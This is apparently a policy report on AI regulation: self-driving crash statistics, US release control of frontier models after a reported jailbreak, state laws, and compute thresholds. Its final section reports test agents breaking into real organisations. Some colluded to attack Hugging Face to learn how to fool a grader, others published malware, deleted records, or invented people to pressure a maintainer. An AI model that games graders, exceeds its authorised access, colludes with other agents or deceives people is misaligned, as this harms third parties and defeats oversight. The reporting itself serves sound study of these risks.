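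The required distance also depends on how safe the human drivers are. Koopman and Widen give more recent rates of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. At those rates, self-driving cars would have to travel about 222 million miles without a death to show that they match the average American driver, and 576 million to show that they match the average British one. If careful British drivers had two thirds of the average death rate, as in the example, the distance would rise to 864 million miles. Britain's decision to test behaviour instead looks sensible, because its low death rate and its choice of a stricter standard both increase the distance needed.

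### What Waymo's record shows

Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the five areas where it has driven most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
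| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of total traffic. Waymo excludes motorways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the number of human injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. The last adjustment helps Waymo only slightly, since the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it.

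The baseline has more influence on the results for individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. But its cars crashed slightly more often in San Francisco, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 0.56. The reduction is larger in San Francisco only because the human rate there is 6.71, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. A regulator who read only the percentages could conclude that Waymo's cars crash less often in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

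Outside researchers have reached similar overall results. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

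The institute had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because companies must report far smaller bumps than people do. It kept 22% of the 736 crashes that all companies had on public roads with the automation engaged, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so the reduction was 68%. It would have been 36% if the researchers had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes to be reportable. The injury figure depends less on such judgements. Among the three cities with a reasonable amount of data, the institute found the smallest reduction in San Francisco, at 35%, the reverse of Waymo's ranking. The overall result seems much more reliable than the result for any one city.

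Insurance claims provide a measure of safety that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, the figures were 86% and 90%. This answers the common objection that Waymo looks good only because its cars are newer.

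Nobody has tested Waymo directly against the careful driver of British law. Waymo's engineers simulate how an unimpaired, attentive driver would respond to a dangerous situation, but no public record shows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo's injury crash rate is so far below the average driver's that comparing it with a careful driver's instead may not matter much. If careless drivers covered a tenth of the miles, they would have to account for about 84% of all injury crashes for the remaining drivers to be as safe as Waymo. For a company whose cars were only 20% better than average, whether they met the standard would depend on which driver was used.

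Most of this evidence also concerns one company, Waymo. American regulators require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers it. The institute counted 50 reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not say whether either number was high. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but a company with a reassuring mix could still crash far too often.

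### Dangerous driving without a crash

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that human drivers are a poor standard because public transport is far safer than cars of any kind. It also lists behaviour that the institute's study left out. Waymo's cars have passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles and parked in bike lanes. One hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica in 2026. A single collision is weak evidence of how often the cars crash, but passing a school bus while children are getting off is dangerous even if the car hits nobody.

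American federal law deals with such behaviour mainly through recalls, which require a specific defect and a remedy. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives robotaxis that drive into floodwater as an example of a fault that recalls address. It also identifies a gap in this system, since a regulator does not recall a car simply for crashing more often than others if nobody can find the reason. The American regulator must find a defect, whereas a British company will need authorisation before its cars may drive themselves.

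Recalls and crash rates therefore reveal different problems. A car that ignores school buses can still have a good average crash rate if it avoids many other accidents. A recall can fix the school bus problem without revealing that the car is mediocre at everything else. The British draft partly covers both by requiring a car to obey traffic law and meet the general standard of safety.

### The cost of waiting

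Keeping a safer car off the road also causes injuries. Waymo estimates that at over 4 million miles a week, its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, a one-year suspension would lead to about 46 more such crashes. Few regulators of AI agents can quantify the harm of delay this way.

The estimate assumes that average human drivers would otherwise cover the same miles. If some passengers would have taken a bus, the benefit is smaller. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before the extra traffic cancelled the gain.

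*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios they examined, and in most of them in the short term too. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, also published by RAND in 2017, describes two of these scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in the US in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070.

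The case for early release depends on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. Suppose a self-driving fleet replaces human driving that would kill ten people a year. The fleet is now 10% safer than people, so it saves one life a year. With experience on the road, it becomes 90% safer after five years and then saves nine lives a year. Over ten years, early release saves 50 lives. If the cars would take ten years to improve that much without road experience, a regulator who waits saves nobody in that time. But if engineers could make the same improvement in five years through simulation and supervised testing, waiting would save 45 lives, only five fewer than early release.

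The model also assumes that the public tolerates the early crashes. If an accident in the first year led the government to ban the fleet for the remaining nine years, early release would save one life instead of 50. Kalra acknowledges this risk and thinks the right standard is probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. In 2023 a self-driving car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her, and Cruise's robotaxi service no longer exists. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded a self-driving company but states that he did not influence the report.

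The minimum a regulator sets may also affect how safe companies try to make their cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that requiring cars to be "at least as good" as people may lead companies to make them only as safe as required. Waymo's record shows that a company may aim much higher, but Waymo's reputation depends on safety in a way that a later, cheaper competitor's might not. A minimum that rises as the best cars improve would counter this, but it would put some burden on new companies.

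### New victims and shared faults

Even when self-driving cars save lives overall, they will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose human drivers would have killed ten people in a city and the cars kill two. Those two would probably not have been among the ten, and their families could reasonably say that the lower death toll did not benefit them.

One reply is that nobody knew in advance who the two would be, so each person, including the two who died, had reason to prefer the cars beforehand. This works only if the risk fell for everyone. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians are put at greater risk to make occupants safer, and most pedestrians never agreed to that. European ethics advisers recommended in 2020 that no category of road user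 should face a higher risk. The British draft is slightly weaker and rules out a "disproportionate increase in risk" for any group.

Waymo's figures show no such transfer so far, since injury crashes fell by at least 82% each for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The mix of crashes did change, with front-to-rear collisions making up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo still had 48% fewer of these collisions than expected. According to Streetsblog, the insurers' institute found that its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, so other drivers are probably hitting Waymo's cars from behind. The categories are also broad enough that a fault mainly endangering wheelchair users could go unnoticed in the pedestrian total.

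Early release raises a similar problem. If regulators allow cars that are more dangerous than human drivers because experience will improve them, today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of later ones, as Utah's first patients do, but without being asked for their consent. RAND's main proposal avoids this because its cars are already 10% safer than the average human driver when they go on sale. RAND's 2016 article also considered allowing cars that were not quite as safe as human drivers, which would need a much stronger justification.

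Thousands of cars run the same software, like the copies of the shopping agent, so a faulty update could affect the whole fleet within hours. Koopman and Widen add that many cars could also fail at once if a power cut disables traffic lights or mobile networks are overloaded. A long record offers limited protection because Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, and a new version can introduce a fault that the earlier miles would not reveal.

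Waymo's own crash rates show how quickly a regulator might notice a dangerous update. If an update made every car as dangerous as an average driver, the fleet would have 0.84 serious-injury crashes on average over 4 million miles, roughly a week's driving, with a 43% chance of none. After four weeks, the chance of none would be about 3%. Injury crashes of any severity would reveal the problem sooner, because they would rise from about three a week to 15. This is a good reason to release an update to a few cars first and to watch minor injuries closely, although data on minor injuries would not reveal a fault that causes only rare, deadly crashes.

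### What carries over to other agents

A mile is a convenient unit because it measures both exposure to danger and, roughly, the service that passengers want. Without mileage, a fleet could look more dangerous simply because it was growing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that the monthly number of reported self-driving incidents rose very slightly, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Neither trend is statistically significant, however, and the study divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

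Agents that do one repetitive job have a comparable unit. Utah can count dangerous renewals per 1,000 prescriptions, and an employer can count wrongful rejections per 1,000 applications. Both could measure the same rates for people doing the same work. The human standard could work well for these agents if regulators collected those human rates first.

There is no agreed unit for comparing a general assistant's safety with a person's, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose a clerk makes ten mistakes in 1,000 invoices and an agent makes five. The agent is twice as safe per invoice, but if it handles 20 times as many invoices an hour, it makes ten times as many mistakes an hour. If its mistakes cost £500 each on average and the clerk's cost £50, the agent's errors cost £2,500 per 1,000 invoices, compared with £500 for the clerk's. An agent that answers email and books travel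 needs further units, and there is no obvious way to combine a leaked message with a missed flight.

Benefits are also harder to weigh for an assistant than for a self-driving car. The injuries a car causes can be compared with the injuries it prevents, but an assistant mostly saves people time or money while putting their privacy and security at risk. A positive balance of risks would therefore leave out most of what makes the assistant useful. Attackers also make an assistant's past record a weaker guide to its future safety. Past crash rates predict future ones fairly well because most crashes are accidents, but a thief who finds an instruction that fools one agent will use it again on others. A million safe payments made before anyone discovered the trick would be little evidence that the next thousand will be safe.

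The British approach of describing a careful person may transfer to AI agents better than a crash rate would. A careful bookkeeper who receives an invoice with new bank details telephones the supplier before paying. A regulator could send an agent 1,000 such invoices and count how often it checked, without measuring the safety of everything else it does. The test would need to be much longer than one for a person. A driving examiner can judge a learner in under an hour because people who handle one junction well can usually handle a slightly different one, but an agent may fail when a small detail changes.

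The American reporting system has collected reports of self-driving crashes since 2021, but regulators still cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies because the system never required companies to report mileage. A similar system for agents should require companies from the start to report how many tasks of each type their agents attempt, along with any incidents. The extra cost would be small because companies already log what their agents do. Regulators would also not have to rely on companies to volunteer their figures.

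## The United States: government control over the release of frontier models

Regulators of self-driving cars can count crashes once the cars are on the road. American officials have been less willing to wait for that kind of evidence with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the newest ones can find and exploit software flaws. Most agents run on a model made by someone else, so holding back a model also holds back the agents that companies would have built on it.

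Congress has not passed a law requiring a licence to release an AI model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless describes a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders still do not know which models the system covers, who has read its rules, or whether a company under review may share its model with a foreign government.

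### A voluntary order

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

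Early access is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same model. But a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to both groups, so a high score on the test indicates both danger and benefit. The order contains no rule for weighing the danger against the benefit.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the same section creates a government benchmark for dangerous capability, which a mandatory system would need. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorising them, and the order invoked none. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on export law instead.

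### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

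In his letter, Lutnick cited legal powers over technology essential to national security and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, but he did not explain the danger. The specific concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them.

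The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the government's case that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputes the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

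Anthropic compared Fable 5 with the tools attackers already had, and on that comparison, withdrawing the model prevented almost no harm. Its evidence comes from its own tests, but anyone with access to the eight models and the Amazon report could repeat them. The government could reply that one small breach may lead to larger ones. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened Mythos 5's full abilities. If that account is correct, the comparison with weaker models doesn't show how much harm the withdrawal prevented.

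Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as S&P Global (2026) reports. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the withdrawal and found both extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because even strong safeguards may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether that was the government's reasoning.

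The letter was also poorly targeted. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could still have used the jailbreak, but a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used the model to help fix it. Lutnick did not exempt the company's foreign employees until two weeks later.

### How the government changed its mind

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

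In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably safe, so the extra protection left users with a less useful model even after the withdrawal ended.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. The June order had invited companies to volunteer roughly the same things. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process, and after the events of June they are unlikely to regard that process as optional.

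The legal basis for those tools is uncertain. Fable 5 customers send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, but never receive the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. It finds the reply weak because export rules treat releasing a finished program differently from releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. A customer with employees in Canada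 sued on 23 June to overturn the letter.

### What users and defenders lost

Nobody has published an estimate of the losses from the 19-day suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a typical user lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. That difference was probably small for somebody drafting a letter.

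It mattered more to people who defend computer networks. Organisations using Mythos 5 went two weeks without their strongest tool for finding flaws, and longer if they were not on the approved list. Axios reported that allied governments suffered too. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings. She called the response an "own goal" for national defence, because Amazon's researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask. If she is right, the government took the model's main benefit as evidence that it was dangerous.

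A short delay in public release could, however, help defenders, provided that they keep their own access. Defenders need time to install a repair after they learn of a flaw, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. The June letter cut off both groups, whereas the executive order would have given defenders a head start.

### GPT-5.6 goes to a short list

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had requested this limit after seeing what the models could do, and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer.

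OpenAI complied but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders. The company judged that its strongest model did not reach its highest risk category, because the model found flaws in two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack without help. OpenAI accepted that its tests could not capture every use, and it used the preview to check whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. A staged release is useful for this because a laboratory cannot easily reproduce the range of customer requests.

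The administration cleared the broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report. In the same report, two people familiar with the matter said the administration would now decide which organisations got early access to new models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank usually friendly to the technology industry, had reached the same conclusion as Conner in June.

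### The unpublished criteria

The government finished its voluntary framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under freedom of information law on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

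On 30 October officials refused to release any part of another 30 records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index they supplied instead, which lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The public therefore knows the framework's title, length and date, and what the June order required it to contain, but not the score at which a model counts as dangerous, what a developer can do to lower the risk, or whether officials consider benefits.

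Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the test questions leaked, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which flaws officials worry about. But the government could publish what the tests cover and the standard for passing without revealing the questions. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers have already read the framework, while most open-source developers have not.

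Without the criteria, nobody can tell a careful regulator from a vindictive one. Suppose one official blocks any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and another blocks models from companies the president dislikes. Both could send the same unexplained letter. Vindictiveness is a plausible suspicion in Anthropic's case, since the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary celebrated the export controls. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that such a system would let a president secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

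### California and New York leave the weighing to the firm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but neither state approves models before release.

| | Federal practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
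| Who is covered | Developers of models that the NSA director designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500m in yearly revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds |
| Who decides on release | The developer, under pressure from officials | The developer | The developer |
| What the public sees | The order, but not the framework | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same |
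| Deadline for reporting incidents | None in the order | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | None for declining to take part, but export law carries its own | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in damage. The harm must also result from certain kinds of events, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The shopping agent's £10 billion disaster might qualify, but its £400 errors would not.

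The developer decides how much of this risk is acceptable, writes that limit into its framework and must then follow it. California can fine a developer for breaking its own rules or misleading the public about them, but not for setting lax rules. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

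The fines are small for these companies. A developer with revenue of $50bn a year takes in $1m about every ten minutes. Britain's competition regulator could in principle fine the same company $5bn. The laws therefore rely heavily on publicity. Unlike the federal framework, they give investors, journalists and rival laboratories something to examine, but publicity cannot stop a company that is willing to be criticised.

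The federal government has tried to override laws of this kind. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies cannot follow 50 different ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding, and called for a federal law to override state AI laws. The order cannot itself repeal those laws; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The argument that state laws burden companies has also looked weaker since June, because neither state law has ever taken a model away from its users.

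### Counting operations

Both states use a compute threshold to decide who is covered. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over and over as the model processes text. A common estimate of the work involved is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of text

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion pieces of text (each usually a word or part of one) takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵, operations. This is just below the states' threshold of 10²⁶ but well above 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

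Legislators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford that much computing. When the Biden administration adopted 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold in 2023, hardly any existing model reached it.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, because a smaller training run can then produce an equally capable model. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024, an equally capable one would take about 7 × 10²⁵ in 2025, and the state laws would not count it as a frontier model. By 2027 such a model would take about 7 × 10²⁴ and would fall below the EU's threshold as well, though it would be just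 as dangerous.

This problem only partly weakens SB 53, because the law covers a developer once it has trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold. One such model is enough to require the developer to publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a report on each new model applies only to models that are themselves above 10²⁶. California could therefore receive a full report on a large, mediocre model and none on a smaller one that can break into networks. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

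The June dispute shows another weakness of compute thresholds. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic considered one safe for the public and the other suitable only for vetted defenders, but a count of training operations barely distinguishes them. Likewise, an agent that must ask before every step and one that acts alone may run on the same model. Compute works better as a reason to test a model than as a measure of its danger. The federal capability test is closer to what matters, but a company can't check its model against a classified score the way it can check its operation count against a published number. OpenAI has since proposed another measure, based on how well a model predicts text.

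### Whether governments should be able to stop a release

The best argument for release control is that some releases are irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can copy and run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that the developer then loses control of the model. A fine under SB 53 would come too late, and the developer would bear only a small part of the damage.

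The argument is weaker for a model that stays on its maker's computers, because the maker can shut it off. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within hours. The shutdown could not have recovered anything attackers had already stolen, but it would have ended their access to the model.

The case for a review depends heavily on whether the company can withdraw the model after release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model is worth $20m a day to its users, so a 30-day review costs them $600m, and that reviewers catch half of the models that would cause a disaster. If the company can switch the model off in time to limit the damage to $2bn, the review is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster exceeds 60%. If the company is about to publish the weights and the damage could reach $100bn, that threshold falls to 1.2%. Letting trusted partners use the model during the review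 would lower both thresholds. By this reasoning, the government should concentrate on developers who publish their weights, most of whom have not seen the framework.

Many critics of the June letter accept that the government needs some power to stop a release. Anthropic supports such a power under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Conner would allow temporary restrictions if officials had to disclose them, courts could review them, and perhaps Congress could overrule them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include the safeguards that protect free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. American courts have long required film censors to decide quickly, under definite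 standards and subject to review by a judge.

Kessler told the same congressional hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A government that learns of a dangerous flaw cannot wait for Congress to pass a statute, and a letter is faster. Officials could act at once by letter and still be required to explain why within, say, a week.

Anthropic and its partners have proposed a scale for jailbreaks that suggests what those reasons might look like. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. It would probably score high on ease, since it mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials who disagreed could say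 which score they thought was wrong.

The scale measures only harm, so a statute would also need to account for the benefits of keeping a model available. Officials could state how many people use the model, what those people can use in its place, and how long defenders would be without it. They could also explain why a milder step, such as blocking security questions for everyone until the company had a fix, would not be enough. In June, that step would have left most users with nearly all of the model's capabilities.

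## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers while the agents' developers were still testing them. This contradicted the assumption behind release controls, that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when its maker releases it. Companies and governments run such tests to learn how well a model could attack a network before criminals can use it. They usually switch off some safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack.

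Investigators have tried to establish why the agents broke in. An agent's "motive" here means the explanation that best fits its written reasoning and the actions that followed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of security exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

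OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and took credentials for its internal messaging. They also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. According to an earlier OpenAI statement (2026), they used accounts on four other services as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and data sets its users rely on. The known damage was therefore small compared with the access the agents gained.

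Impossible tasks led to the attack. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Many agents had already found the required answer by a shortcut but believed an automatic grader would check how they had found it. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. The grader never checked how agents found their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

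Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon joined in, partly because they generally tended to help other agents. None of this suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. The behaviour is still a concern because agents in ordinary jobs also have goals and sometimes get impossible tasks.

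Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. They could have known sooner, because a team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

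OpenAI did not pay for the outside investigation, but it set the dates covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators had six days on site and too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. Their agreement also excluded the question a regulator would most like answered, which is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

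### Seven runs at Anthropic, ten in Britain

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

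The four incidents happened in seven test runs. In each, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records when it attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

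In its July report, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that account in its September assessment and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model attacked about as readily as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator acting on the July report would have required better network settings but no changes to the model.

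In the third case, a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

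AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions made it look unsolvable without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The evidence is mixed on whether the agents knew the people were real.

### What the incidents say about risk

A regulator might try to turn these cases into a rate.

| Tests | Runs | Runs that went out of bounds | Share |
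|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI, July exercises | Tens of thousands | About 700 | A few percent at most |
| Anthropic, first search | About 141,000 | 6 | 0.004% |

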